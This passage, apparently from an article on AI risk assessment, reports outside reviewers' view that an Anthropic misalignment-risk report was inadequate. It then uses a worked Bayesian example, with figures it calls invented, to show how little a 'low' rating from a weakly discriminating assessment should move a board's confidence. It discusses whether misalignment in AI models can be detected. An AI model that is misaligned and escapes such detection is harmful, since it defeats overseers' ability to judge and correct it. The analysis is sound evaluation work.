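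Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but they found its report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their agreement rested more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and that reason will weaken as the models improve. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The last point matters most for anyone who has to act on the rating. Suppose a board thinks, before it reads the assessment, that there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is low. The assessment rates the risk "low" in 95 percent of cases where that is true, but also in 70 percent of cases where it is false. These figures are invented. After a "low" rating, the board should raise its confidence only slightly:

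(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 84 percent

If the assessment wrongly rated only 10 percent of the dangerous cases "low", the same rating would raise the board's confidence to 97 percent.
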